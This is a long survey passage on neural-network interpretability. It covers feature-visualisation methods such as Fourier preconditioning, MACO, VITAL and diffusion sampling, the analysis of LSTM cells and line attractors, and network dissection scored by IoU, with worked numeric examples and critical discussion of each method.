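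These pictures look the most like photographs, but Olah and colleagues warn that it may be unclear which parts come from the network under study and which from the generator. The problem can be severe. For the two-pixel unit, a generator trained only on uniform pictures could produce only images with $x_1 = x_2$. With the first penalty, the best of these is (2, 2), which has no contrast but still gives an activation of 8.

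### Fourier coordinates, transformations and diversity

Olah and colleagues obtained readable pictures without a learned generator. They described the image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine, and let the search adjust the waves instead of the pixels. The inverse Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z)$$

Here $z$ holds the adjustable values, and $w$ is larger for broad waves because they are much stronger in photographs. A step of a given size therefore changes the broad patterns more. Olah and colleagues also measured how strongly the three colours vary together in the training images and removed that correlation from the search.

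They call this preconditioning, which is different from adding a penalty. For the two-pixel unit, the waves are the average of the pixels and half their difference. If the search takes large steps in the average and small ones in the difference, it follows another route but still ends at (3, 1). A deep network has many local maxima, so the route affects which one the search reaches. Preconditioning therefore also influences the picture, but it does not penalise edges.

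The method also shifts, rotates and rescales the image at random, which turns the objective into an average over transformations $\tau$:

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[f\left(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z))\right)\right]$$

A pattern that excites the unit only at one exact position and angle scores badly on this average.

A single synthesised image can still mislead because a unit may respond to several kinds of input. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had tried starting the search from varied photographs, with limited success. Olah and colleagues optimised several images together and rewarded them for differing. For each image $a$ they computed a table $G_a$, whose entry for units $i$ and $j$ is the product of the two activations, summed over all positions. The table records which units are active in the same places, regardless of where those places are. The diversity term is the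 negative similarity of the tables:

$$C = -\sum_a \sum_{b \neq a} \frac{\mathrm{vec}(G_a) \cdot \mathrm{vec}(G_b)}{\lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_a) \rVert \, \lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_b) \rVert}$$

For one unit, the single synthesised image contained eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. A set of images synthesised to differ from one another included some without eyes and one with upward curves, which suggested that the unit responded mainly to the texture of fur. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this and included a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur. However, making the images differ can introduce unrelated details, including eyes, and Olah and colleagues say that the benefits of different diversity terms are poorly understood.

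Pictures synthesised for units in GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, progress from edges to textures, then to patterns and parts of objects in deeper layers, as a 2017 Google Research post describes. This supports Zeiler and Fergus's account of the layers using synthesised images rather than photographs. The prior makes every picture smoother, but it is much the same for shallow and deep units, so it can't easily explain the differences between them. Comparing units in this way is safer than drawing conclusions from a single image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018) released the tools as a library called Lucid, which later researchers used as a standard baseline.

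### Activation atlases

A picture of a unit at its maximum does not show what usually happens in a layer, where many units are active together. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) addresses this by mapping the combinations of activations that occur in real photographs. Google Research's post of the same title sets out the steps:

1. Run one million photographs through the network and, for each, record the activations of all the layer's units at one random position.
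2. Use UMAP, a method for reducing long lists of numbers to two coordinates, to place similar lists close together on a plane.
3. Draw a grid over the plane and average the lists in each cell.
4. Synthesise an image whose activations match each average.

The atlas of InceptionV1 has regions for animal ears, plants, buildings and food. Each cell is labelled with the class that its average activations most support, and larger cells represent more of the recorded activations. The atlas is built only from combinations of activations that occur in practice, whereas a search for one unit's maximum may produce a combination that does not. But the average of quite different combinations may not match any of them, and the cell images, like other synthesised images, depend on a prior.

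### MACO and the strength of each wave

The Fourier method works poorly on many later networks. Fel and colleagues examined images it made for a vision transformer, a classifier that divides a picture into patches and exchanges information between them. The images contained far more energy in fine waves than photographs do, and adding more random transformations did not fix this.

Their method, magnitude-constrained optimisation or MACO, fixes the strength of every wave. A wave has a magnitude $r$, its strength, and a phase $\varphi$, which sets where its crests fall. MACO takes the average magnitudes from ImageNet photographs and lets the search change only the phases:

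$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[f\left(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\right)\right]$$

The justification for MACO is that people recognise objects mainly from phase. MACO needs no $\lambda$ and only two transformations, random crops and added noise. It can also make parts of an image transparent where the gradient was small during the search.

With two pixels, the phase of each wave is its sign. If photographs had an average brightness of 2 and an average half-difference of 0.5, MACO would produce (2.5, 1.5) for both $3x_1 + x_2$ and $30x_1 + x_2$. The unit determines which pixel is brighter, but the size of the difference comes from the photographs. In a full-sized image the phases leave far more freedom, but the strength of each wave still comes from ImageNet.

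Fel and colleagues made 500 class images for each of three networks and gave them to six other classifiers. For the vision transformer, these classifiers named the intended class for 48% to 84% of MACO's images, compared with 25% to 62% for the Fourier method. MACO's images were also closer to photographs of the class, with a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 242, compared with 258 for the Fourier method. FID compares two sets of images using features computed by a separate network, and a lower value means they are more similar. In a test with 174 people, MACO's images helped participants predict which of two partly covered photographs would excite a unit more.

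They also removed parts of the method one after another on FlexiViT, another vision transformer. Lower is better in the first two columns of results.

| Version | Distance from class photographs | FID | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 571.7 | 211.0 | 5.12 |
| Without transparency | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| Also without crops | 680.1 | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| Also without noise | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
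| Fourier method | 673.3 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Fourier without transformations | 735.9 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

Removing the crops and noise more than doubled the class score but made the images less natural. The images that excite an output most are therefore not the ones that resemble photographs. Complete MACO still produces higher scores and more natural images than the complete Fourier method, so some priors are better than others, not just stronger.

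These measures favour images that resemble photographs, and MACO partly builds in that resemblance. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that realistic images need not explain a network well, and that showing a spurious feature may require an image whose spectrum differs from that of natural images.

The choice of unit can matter as much as the prior. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) used MACO to picture the units that contributed most to a prediction, and checked whether the pictures preserved what had driven that prediction. Top-1 accuracy was 92% for ResNet-50 but only 11% for a vision transformer. The transformer's accuracy rose to 99% when they instead maximised the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a few active features from a large learned set.

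### VITAL and the statistics of real images

Synthesised images often repeat one motif, such as an eye, all over the picture, because every copy adds to the activation. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) avoids this by adjusting the image until its activations inside the network have a similar distribution to those of reference photographs, instead of maximising the activation. For a class, the references are random photographs of that class. For an inner unit, they are the patches of training photographs that excite it most.

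VITAL compares distributions of activations by sorting them. Suppose one unit's activations at three positions are 5, 1 and 3 in the synthesised image and 2, 8 and 4 in the reference. Each synthesised value's target is the reference value of the same rank, so the targets are 8, 2 and 4. The loss is the mean squared difference, (9 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 3.7. The search reduces this loss across several layers. Activations don't have to match position by position, so the image need not copy a photograph's layout, but an image with 20 eyes will not match references that contain two.

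If most of the reference photographs of birds contain grass, their statistics include the grass too, which is a problem that synthesised images were supposed to solve. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much it contributed to the target unit, so grass should receive little weight for a beak unit. This works only as well as the scores do, and the tests of guided backpropagation showed that methods for assigning credit to parts of an image can be wrong.

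Görgün and colleagues gave the class images back to the network that had produced them, and then to CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text. Their results for ResNet-50 include DeepInversion, which combines a class score with feature statistics.

| Images | Accuracy, same network | FID | Accuracy, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 21.3% | 422.4 | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 360.7 | 12.9% |
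| DeepInversion | 100.0% | 35.8 | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 58.8 | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | not given | not given | 69.1% |

MACO's 29.4% is surprising, because in Fel and colleagues' experiment six other classifiers recognised 82% to 97% of the images it made for a similar network. That experiment used different settings, including larger images (512 pixels wide instead of 224). The gap suggests that such comparisons depend heavily on how each method is run.

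The VITAL study also tested its images on 58 people. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how well an image matched a class name, rated how well an image of an inner unit matched the photographs that excite it, and described images in their own words. In the two rating tasks, VITAL received about ten times as many scores of 4 or 5 as the other methods. In the free descriptions, its median similarity to the correct class name was more than 0.2 higher than theirs. At the 5th percentile, its similarity was near 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the others.

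This is good evidence that people can recognise what VITAL's images depict. The rating task for inner units is less informative about the units themselves, because VITAL builds its images to match the kind of photographs used in the task. An image that copied the grass as well as the beak might score highly. VITAL also did best in another test modelled on Fel and colleagues' study.

### Sampling instead of maximising

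Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a single best image is the wrong thing to look for. Let $p(x)$ be the distribution of natural images. Among all distributions $q$ whose average activation reaches a chosen level, they look for the one closest to $p$. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler, or KL, divergence, which is the average of $\log(q/p)$ over images drawn from $q$. At the minimum, $\log(q/p)$ equals $\beta f(x)$ plus a constant, so

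$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta f(x)}$$

This formula makes natural images more probable the more they excite the unit. A higher required activation means a larger $\beta$.

The two-pixel example would fit it exactly if the pixels of natural images followed independent bell curves centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, because $\log p$ would then be $-\tfrac{1}{2}(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$ plus a constant. With $\beta = 1$, $q$ is then a bell-shaped cloud around (3, 1). Activation maximisation returns the centre of this cloud, while Zhou and colleagues draw samples from all of it. With two pixels the centre is a fair summary, but with 150,528 values a typical sample lies about 388 standard deviations from the centre and almost none lie close to it. Similarly, the most probable image under pure random noise is uniform grey, which looks nothing like noise.

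There is no known formula for $p$ for photographs, so the method uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise in many small steps. At each step, the method also nudges the image towards higher activation. Zhou and colleagues applied it to features that they had extracted from DINOv3, a large vision model, with a variant of the sparse autoencoder.

The new method was compared with MACO and DiffExplainer on 100 randomly chosen features. DiffExplainer searches for a text prompt that makes an image generator produce images that excite the feature. All three methods reached similar activations, between 15.3 and 16.5. On QualiCLIP, an automatic measure of image quality, the new method scored 0.58, DiffExplainer 0.33 and MACO 0.42. On NRQM, another such measure, the new method and DiffExplainer were nearly tied at 6.78 and 6.75, while MACO scored 4.49. Four people rated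 how clearly each set of four images conveyed a shared meaning, on a scale from 1 to 4. The new method averaged 2.92, DiffExplainer 1.95 and MACO 1.92. Two AI raters also preferred the new method.

Four human raters is a small sample, and a diffusion model will tend to do well on image quality whatever feature it depicts. Zhou and colleagues did not compare their method with VITAL. They acknowledge that a prior of natural images may hide unnatural patterns that influence the model, and that their sampler is slower and needs more memory than optimisation-based methods.

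### Readable images and faithful ones

Olah and colleagues place the methods on a spectrum from unrestricted search to dataset examples. Images made with a weak prior are hard to read, and a strong prior makes them readable partly by adding content that has little to do with the unit.

Zhou and colleagues guided image synthesis by both one feature's activation and how well the image matched a fixed text prompt. As they increased the weight of the prompt, the images changed dramatically, but the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. Much of the content in an image that strongly excites a unit can therefore come from a preference imposed from outside the network, such as the prompt, rather than from the unit itself.

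Defenders of synthesised images reply that these images can separate the features that excite a unit from those that merely accompany them, such as the lawns in photographs of dogs. A synthesised image with fur and a snout but no grass is evidence that a dog-face unit doesn't need the lawn to respond. This argument is strongest for weak priors, such as a penalty on fine detail, which doesn't favour dogs over lawns. It is weaker for learned generators and for VITAL, which produce the most readable pictures but derive their priors from photographs and so may reproduce the association.

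The other defence is that the images help researchers form hypotheses, which they can then test by other means. Researchers can use optimisation to study how two units act together or how a unit changes during training, even though existing datasets may lack the right photographs. For example, the first image of the fur unit suggested a dog's head, the diverse images suggested fur, and real photographs then supported the second hypothesis. Fel and colleagues likewise recommend the images as a complement to other methods, and cite research in which dataset examples helped people more than synthesised images did. A researcher can also repeat the search with different priors, since a detail that appears under only one of them probably comes from that prior.

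## Watching recurrent cells while the network reads text

Activation maximisation changes pixels by small amounts, but a letter can't turn gradually into another letter. In *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017) give this as the reason the image methods don't carry over to text. Researchers who study recurrent networks have therefore mostly run real text through them and recorded what the cells do.

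### Colouring a text by one cell

Karpathy and colleagues trained networks to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the source code of the Linux kernel. The novel has 3,258,246 characters and almost no markup, while the source code has 6,206,996 characters and a strict structure of brackets and indentation. The networks were LSTMs, plain recurrent networks and gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are a simpler variant of the LSTM. Each network had one to three layers, and the LSTMs had between 64 and 512 cells per layer.

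"Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks" examines a cell by running text through a trained LSTM and colouring each character by tanh(c), where c is the cell's value at that character. Red is −1 and blue is +1. If a cell tracks quotations, the text inside quotation marks appears in one colour and the rest in another.

Several cells had patterns that were easy to describe. One started each line at a high value and declined with every character, so its value gave the approximate position in the line. Another turned on inside quotation marks. In the Linux code, some cells turned on inside comments and strings or inside the parentheses after an "if", and one became more active as indentation deepened.

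The quotation cell held its state for about 230 characters, although training passed corrections back through only 100, so no correction could directly connect the two ends of such a long quotation. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the cell first learned from shorter quotations and then generalised. This is plausible, because "keep the value until the closing mark" is the same rule for 30 characters as for 230. They also compared the LSTM during training with networks that receive only the last few characters. Its predictions at first resembled those of a network with one character of context, then two, three and four. This fits their explanation, but these contexts are much shorter than the 100-character training limit.

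The colours show what a cell stores, which may differ from what it passes on. A bright blue cell has no effect on the current prediction while its output gate is closed.

### What the gates do over a whole text

A coloured passage covers only a few hundred characters, so Karpathy and colleagues also recorded how often each gate was nearly closed (below 0.1) or nearly open (above 0.9) across the test text. They call a gate in either range saturated.

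The forget gates of several cells were almost always above 0.9. A cell whose forget gate is exactly 1 adds up everything that enters it and loses nothing, so Karpathy and colleagues describe these cells as nearly perfect integrators. No cell had a forget gate that was almost always closed, so none completely discarded its previous value at every step. No output gate stayed consistently open or closed.

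A forget gate above the 0.9 threshold does not by itself establish that a cell has a long memory. If nothing new enters the cell, a constant forget gate $f$ leaves a fraction $f^k$ of the value after $k$ characters. After 100 characters, 0.003% remains at 0.9 and 37% at 0.99. After 230 characters, 10% remains at 0.99 and 79% at 0.999. A cell that held a quotation for 230 characters must have had a gate very close to 1 or have kept renewing its value through the input gate, and the saturation counts don't show which.

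In every model, the first layer's gates were near 0 or 1 much less often than those of the higher layers, and Karpathy and colleagues could not explain why. Judging by its gates, the first layer of a GRU barely used the previous hidden state.

### Whether the network uses distant text

If the cells carry useful information over long distances, the network should predict better than a model that uses only nearby text. Karpathy and colleagues compared their networks with n-gram models, which estimate the next character from how often each character followed the same preceding string in the training text. When that string is rare or absent, n-gram models use a shorter one. The comparison used cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability a model gave to the correct character. A lower loss means better prediction.

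| Text | n-gram, 5 characters | n-gram, 9 characters | n-gram, 20 characters | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *War and Peace* | 1.232 | 1.194 | 1.195 | 1.077 |
| Linux code | 1.097 | 0.933 | 0.889 | 0.84 |

If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, a loss of 1.077 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.34 for the correct character, and 1.195 to 0.30. The loss of 1.077 came from a GRU and was slightly lower than the best LSTM's 1.082. On the code, an LSTM had a loss of 0.84 and a GRU did slightly better, at 0.829.

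Karpathy and colleagues call this weak evidence that the networks use information from more than 20 characters back. One reason for caution is that the n-gram models use a smoothing method designed for words. Another is that going from 9 to 20 characters doesn't help the n-gram model on the novel at all, as the table shows. Long strings of prose rarely recur exactly, so a count-based model can't make much use of them, and a recurrent network could outperform it by using the same 20 characters better.

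A breakdown by character is more convincing. In the Linux code, the LSTM's biggest advantages over the 20-character n-gram model included brackets, semicolons and tabs. In *War and Peace*, they included the quotation mark and the carriage return, which comes about every 70 characters, a longer interval than the n-gram model covers. The closing brace in the code is the best test, because its opening brace may be hundreds of characters earlier. When the two were within 20 characters of each other, the LSTM was only slightly better. Its advantage grew as the distance increased to about 60 characters and then slowly declined, while the n-gram model's performance stayed roughly constant.

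These results match the cells well, since a network would need to track line length to predict a carriage return. But Karpathy and colleagues did not switch off the line-length cell to see whether those predictions got worse, so the evidence that the network relies on that particular cell is circumstantial.

They also analysed the errors that remained in *War and Peace*, counting a character as an error if the model gave it a probability below 0.5. The best LSTM made about 140,000 errors on 330,000 characters, or 42%. They removed the errors one category at a time, in this order:

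| Category | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| An n-gram model with at most 9 characters of context was right | 18% |
| The word had appeared recently | 6% |
| The word was rare or absent in training | 9% |
| The character followed a space, quotation mark or newline | 37% |
| Everything else | 30% |

The shares depend on the order of the categories, since an error can belong to several. In the second category, if the LSTM failed to predict the name "Mary" the first time, it usually failed in almost the same way on the next mention, even a few words later. Its cells could keep track of an open quotation for 230 characters, but it did not seem to store a new name and reuse it.

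An LSTM with one twenty-sixth as many weights made 44,000 more errors than the larger network. About 36,000 of these were in the first category, so the larger network had mostly improved at using nearby text. Karpathy and colleagues took this as some evidence that reducing the other errors might require new designs rather than larger networks, though the evidence came from two networks and one novel.

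### How typical the readable cells are

In his blog post *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Karpathy (2015) estimates that about 5% of the cells had learned something interesting and interpretable. That would be about 77 of the 1,536 cells in the best LSTM for *War and Peace*, which has three layers of 512 cells. The figure is an informal impression, and he calls some of his conclusions slightly hand-wavy because the network spreads so much of its information over many cells.

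He chose the examples in the post by looking for cells that seemed interesting or interpretable, and notes that many others were not. The joint paper likewise gives no selection rule or count. One good example is enough to show that training can produce a quotation cell, but the pictures can't show what an average cell does. With more than a thousand cells and many possible patterns, some matches on a short passage could also be accidental. A researcher could rule this out by measuring how often a cell is on inside and outside quotations across the whole test text.

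Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), in *LSTMVis*, found that single cells in networks trained on text or biological sequences rarely had a clear meaning. The few exceptions included cells that responded to quotation marks, brackets and commas. Single cells were easier to interpret in an LSTM trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs. Some turned on at the start of a common chord progression and stayed on until it resolved. Cells may be easiest to interpret when the data contain regular patterns with a clear beginning and end.

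### Searching for groups of cells with LSTMVis

LSTMVis is an interactive tool that lets users start from a phrase and search for the cells that are active throughout it, instead of browsing through cells.

1. The user selects a range of words and a threshold.
2. The tool finds the set $S_1$ of cells whose values stay at or above the threshold for the whole range. The user can also require them to be below it just before or after.
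3. For other ranges in the data, the tool finds the set $S_2$ of cells that meet the same conditions.
4. It ranks those ranges by the number of cells that $S_1$ and $S_2$ share and displays the top 50. Ties go first to the range with fewer additional cells.

Suppose the selected phrase turns on cells 3, 8 and 20. A passage that turns on exactly those cells ranks above one that also turns on cell 41, which in turn ranks above one that turns on only 3 and 8. The user can then compare the matches with annotations that the network never received, such as parts of speech.

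Strobelt and colleagues first trained an LSTM on an artificial language of nested brackets up to four levels deep, with digits that indicate the level. They selected a piece at level four and found several cells that were active there and at other places on the same level. They then studied a two-layer LSTM with 650 cells per layer, trained to predict the next word in newspaper text. When they selected "a very marked improvement", the matches were all noun phrases, even though they began with different words. Selecting a phrase that began with "has invited" returned verb phrases.

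A pattern found in two selections could be a coincidence, and Strobelt and colleagues say that the tool can't confirm a hypothesis by itself. They therefore computed the set of active cells for every noun phrase and verb phrase in an annotated collection and plotted the sets in two dimensions. The two kinds of phrase formed largely separate groups. Together, the cells carry information about phrase type, even where no single cell does. The plot doesn't show whether the network uses that information to predict the next word.

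### Linking cells and words with RNNVis

Ming and colleagues' tool, RNNVis, starts from the observation that nearly every word changes nearly every unit, and that each unit responds to many words. Instead of looking for one meaning per unit, they measured the strength of every link. A unit's expected response to a word $w$ is its average change when the network reads that word:

$$\hat{s}(w) = \frac{1}{n_w}\sum_{t:\,w_t = w}\left(c_t - c_{t-1}\right)$$

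Here $n_w$ is the number of times the word occurs. If a cell changes by 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4 at three occurrences of "she", its expected response is 0.4. RNNVis groups units and words together, so each group of units appears beside the words it responds to most.

In a small LSTM trained to predict the next word, one group of words contained prepositions such as "with" and "for", and another contained modal verbs such as "would" and "could". Two cells responded to "buy" and "sell", but with opposite signs. A plain recurrent network changed its hidden state much more at each word than an LSTM did, which fits the LSTM's reputation for longer memory.

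A unit's average response can hide its function. A cell that tracks quotations might change by +1 at the opening mark and −1 at the closing one. If the text uses the same character for both, the expected response is zero, and the measure would miss one of the clearest cells that Karpathy and colleagues found. RNNVis also displays the spread of responses, where such a cell would stand out, but the grouping uses only the averages.

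RNNVis helped to find a fault in a GRU trained on restaurant reviews. Words such as "bad" and "worst" were missing from the display, although they occurred in the data. This led an expert on the team to discover that the training set had about three positive reviews for every negative one. After the researchers balanced the data and retrained the network, the missing words appeared and test accuracy rose from 88.6% to 91.9%, though this gain is hard to interpret if balancing also changed the test set. In interviews, four other experts explored both networks with RNNVis, and all guessed correctly which one performed better.

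Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018) studied recurrent cells without using text in *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*. They extracted each cell from a trained LSTM, fed it simple signals such as a sudden step or a sine wave, and measured how strongly it responded and how long it took to settle. In a network that classified handwritten digits one pixel at a time, cells that settled quickly in isolation also tended to react sooner when the whole network processed a digit. They report that, in ablation tests, some of these measurements identified important cells. The method applies the same tests to every cell, so it doesn't rely on hand-picked examples. But an isolated cell receives no input from its neighbours, so the measurements describe only part of what it does in the network.

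### The whole hidden state as a running total

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) analysed all the units of a layer together. Their networks read a review word by word and classified it as positive or negative. The traces of individual units looked too complicated to interpret, but two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the hidden state. In untrained networks, the variation was spread over many more directions.

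Strobelt and colleagues, by contrast, had tried projections of the whole state and found that these revealed little. The task may explain the difference, since a network that predicts the next word needs many kinds of information, whereas a sentiment classifier has to produce only one answer.

The analysis relies on fixed points, which are hidden states that stay the same when the network receives no input. Let $F(h, x)$ be the network's update rule for hidden state $h$ and input $x$. To find fixed points, Maheswaranathan and colleagues started from states that occur during normal operation and adjusted them to minimise

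$$q = \frac{1}{N}\lVert h - F(h, 0)\rVert^2$$

where $N$ is the number of units. They accepted a state when $q$ fell below $10^{-8}$ and found about 500 such points for each architecture. The points lay close to a single curve, with positive reviews towards one end and negative reviews towards the other. The curve ran roughly parallel to the direction from which the network computes its answer.

Such a curve is called a line attractor if the state returns to it after a push sideways but stays put after a push along it. To test this, they approximated the network near each fixed point by a linear system. In that system, a word $x$ read $k$ words before the end changes the final state by

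$$\sum_a \lambda_a^k \, r_a \, \ell_a^{\top} J x$$

The matrix $J$ converts the word into an immediate change in the hidden state. Each term of the sum is a mode, a pattern of change that fades at its own rate. The vector $\ell_a$ measures how much of the immediate change enters mode $a$, $\lambda_a^k$ gives the fraction left after $k$ words, and $r_a$ is the direction of that remaining change. The time constant, $\tau_a = 1/|\ln|\lambda_a||$, is the number of words over which the effect falls to about 37% of its initial size. It is about 1,000 words for a mode with $\lambda = 0.999$ and about 1.4 words for one with $\lambda = 0.5$.

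In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest mode had a time constant of around 1,000 words and the next two of around 100. Most others faded quickly. The average review was about 175 words long, so only a few modes could preserve information from its beginning. The slowest mode pointed along the curve of fixed points. Positive and negative words pushed the state in opposite directions along this curve, and neutral words hardly moved it, so the network in effect kept a running total of positive and negative words.

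A simplified example with two cells shows why this is hard to see one cell at a time. Suppose that the running total is the sum of the two values:

| Word | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| table | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2 |
| awful | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

Both cells change at "table", a neutral word, and neither follows the sentiment reliably, but their sum does. Colouring the text by either cell would suggest that it had no clear function, although both are part of a simple mechanism. Some networks do concentrate such information in a single unit, as other researchers found for sentiment in a recurrent language model. But a cell that is unreadable by itself may still contribute to an understandable direction that involves many cells.

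The analysis also explains how a word changes the state, how long the change lasts and how it reaches the output, which a coloured passage doesn't show. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found much the same mechanism in LSTMs, GRUs and two other architectures, across three collections of reviews, although a plain recurrent network trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation. The idea extends beyond two classes. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), networks that sort texts into $N$ classes keep their evidence on a simplex with $N - 1$ dimensions, which is a line for two classes and a triangle for three.

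The linear account is incomplete. It predicted the next hidden state with an error of about 10%, but the errors accumulated over a review, and classification with the linear version was much less accurate than with the LSTM. A running total also ignores word order, so it can't explain how a network handles "not bad". Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected an additional mechanism because their gated networks did better than a bag-of-words model, which also ignores word order. Their accuracies support this mainly on Yelp, where the LSTM reached 95.05% and the bag-of-words model 93.37%. On IMDB film reviews, the bag-of-words model reached 88.53% and beat all four recurrent architectures, the best of which reached 87.96%.

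*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) examined how a GRU handled context in an artificial task where "extremely" strengthened only the next word and "not" had an effect for four steps. The network again had a line attractor with one very slow mode. It also had faster-fading modes associated with "extremely" and "not", which could hold the context briefly while the slow mode kept the total.

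## Scoring units against labelled visual concepts

Like the texts that Strobelt and colleagues used, photographs can be annotated, in this case with outlines around every lamp, wall and tree. Dissection scores units against these outlines, but a unit that passes can still be a poor indicator of whether the labelled concept is present.

### Object detectors in a network trained on scenes

*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) compared two networks with AlexNet's general design. One was trained to sort 1.3 million ImageNet photographs into 1,000 object classes, and the other to sort 2.4 million photographs from the Places collection into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. The scene network's training labels did not mention objects, so a unit that detected beds would have to be a by-product of learning to recognise bedrooms.

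An experiment on whole images gave some reason to expect such units. Zhou and colleagues removed regions from a photograph one at a time, each time choosing the region whose removal least reduced the score for the correct class, until the network misclassified the image. In bedroom photographs, the last regions left included the bed in 87% of cases, a wall in 28% and a window in 21%.

To study single units, the researchers covered small patches of each unit's top images and recorded where this changed the unit's activation. In the last pooling layer, the regions that affected activation averaged about 72 pixels wide, compared with a theoretical receptive field of 195 pixels. The researchers then showed online workers the 60 images that most activated each unit, cropped to these regions. The workers named the common theme and marked the images that did not fit it. About 60% of the units in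 each layer had a theme that fitted more than 75% of the images.

Of the 256 units in the scene network's last pooling layer, 141 detected objects, including 15 for buildings, nine for people and six for lamps. In the object network, 15 units detected dogs, which are common among ImageNet's classes. The number of units that detected an object correlated with how often the object appeared in a collection of scenes (0.54), and more strongly with how often it was the most useful object for recognising a type of scene (0.84). This suggests that training produces detectors for objects that help with the task, though it does not show that the network relies on any particular detector.

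### How network dissection works

Human descriptions are slow to collect for large networks. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced them with a calculation that only requires running labelled images through the network.

1. Collect labelled images. Their dataset, Broden (short for "broadly and densely labeled"), merges five existing collections and covers 1,197 concepts: objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels cover the whole image. An average object has 491 example images and an average scene has 38.
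2. Find the unit's threshold. Record its activations at every position in every image, and choose the value $T_k$ that only the top 0.5% exceed.
3. Enlarge the feature map to the size of the label mask. Bilinear interpolation fills in the missing values by averaging their neighbours. The places where the enlarged map reaches $T_k$ form the unit's region, $M_k(x)$.
4. Compare this region with the region $L_c(x)$ of each concept $c$:

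$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

5. Give the unit the concept with the highest score, and call it a detector if the score is above 0.04.

The sums run over all images with a label in the same category as $c$, so images without texture labels don't affect a texture score. Adding up pixels across images before dividing gives large regions more weight than averaging per-image scores would.

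### What an IoU of 0.05 means

Suppose that, over the whole dataset, the unit's region covers 100 pixels, the concept covers 320, and they share 20. Together they cover 100 + 320 − 20 = 400 pixels, so the IoU is 20/400, or 0.05. The unit counts as a detector even though 80% of its region lies outside the concept and it misses 300 of the concept's 320 pixels.

The match is still much better than chance. If 100 pixels are 0.5% of the dataset, the dataset has 20,000 pixels and the concept covers 1.6% of them. A region of 100 pixels placed at random would share only 1.6 pixels with the concept on average, compared with 20 here. So the unit favours the concept, but its high activations usually occur where the concept is absent.

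The threshold also limits the maximum score. Even if all 100 of the unit's pixels lay inside the concept, the IoU would be only 100/320, or 0.31. For a concept that covers more than about 12.5% of the pixels, the maximum is below 0.04, so no unit could pass. A low IoU can therefore mean either a poor match or a concept that covers many pixels, so it can't be read as a percentage of correct answers.

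Changing the threshold can also change a unit's label. The longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), tested thresholds from the top 0.25% to the top 4%. With looser thresholds, more units received general labels such as colours and textures. At 0.5%, one unit matched paintings and another matched horses, but both matched "brown" best at a loose threshold, so "horse" described only the second unit's strongest responses.

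### Which layers and networks have more detectors

Bau and colleagues checked the labels given to units in an AlexNet trained on scenes. Raters saw the 15 image patches that activated a unit most and decided whether a description fitted most of them. The counts below are grouped by the type of concept described and include only units for which raters had confirmed an earlier human description. The last two rows give the share of descriptions that raters accepted for these units.

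| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Units with a confirmed description | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
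| Human descriptions accepted | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Dissection labels accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

The shift from colours to objects agrees with what Zeiler and Fergus saw in their projections, and the labels from dissection follow the same trend. But raters rejected 29% of the labels in the fifth layer and 63% in the first, even though people could describe these units.

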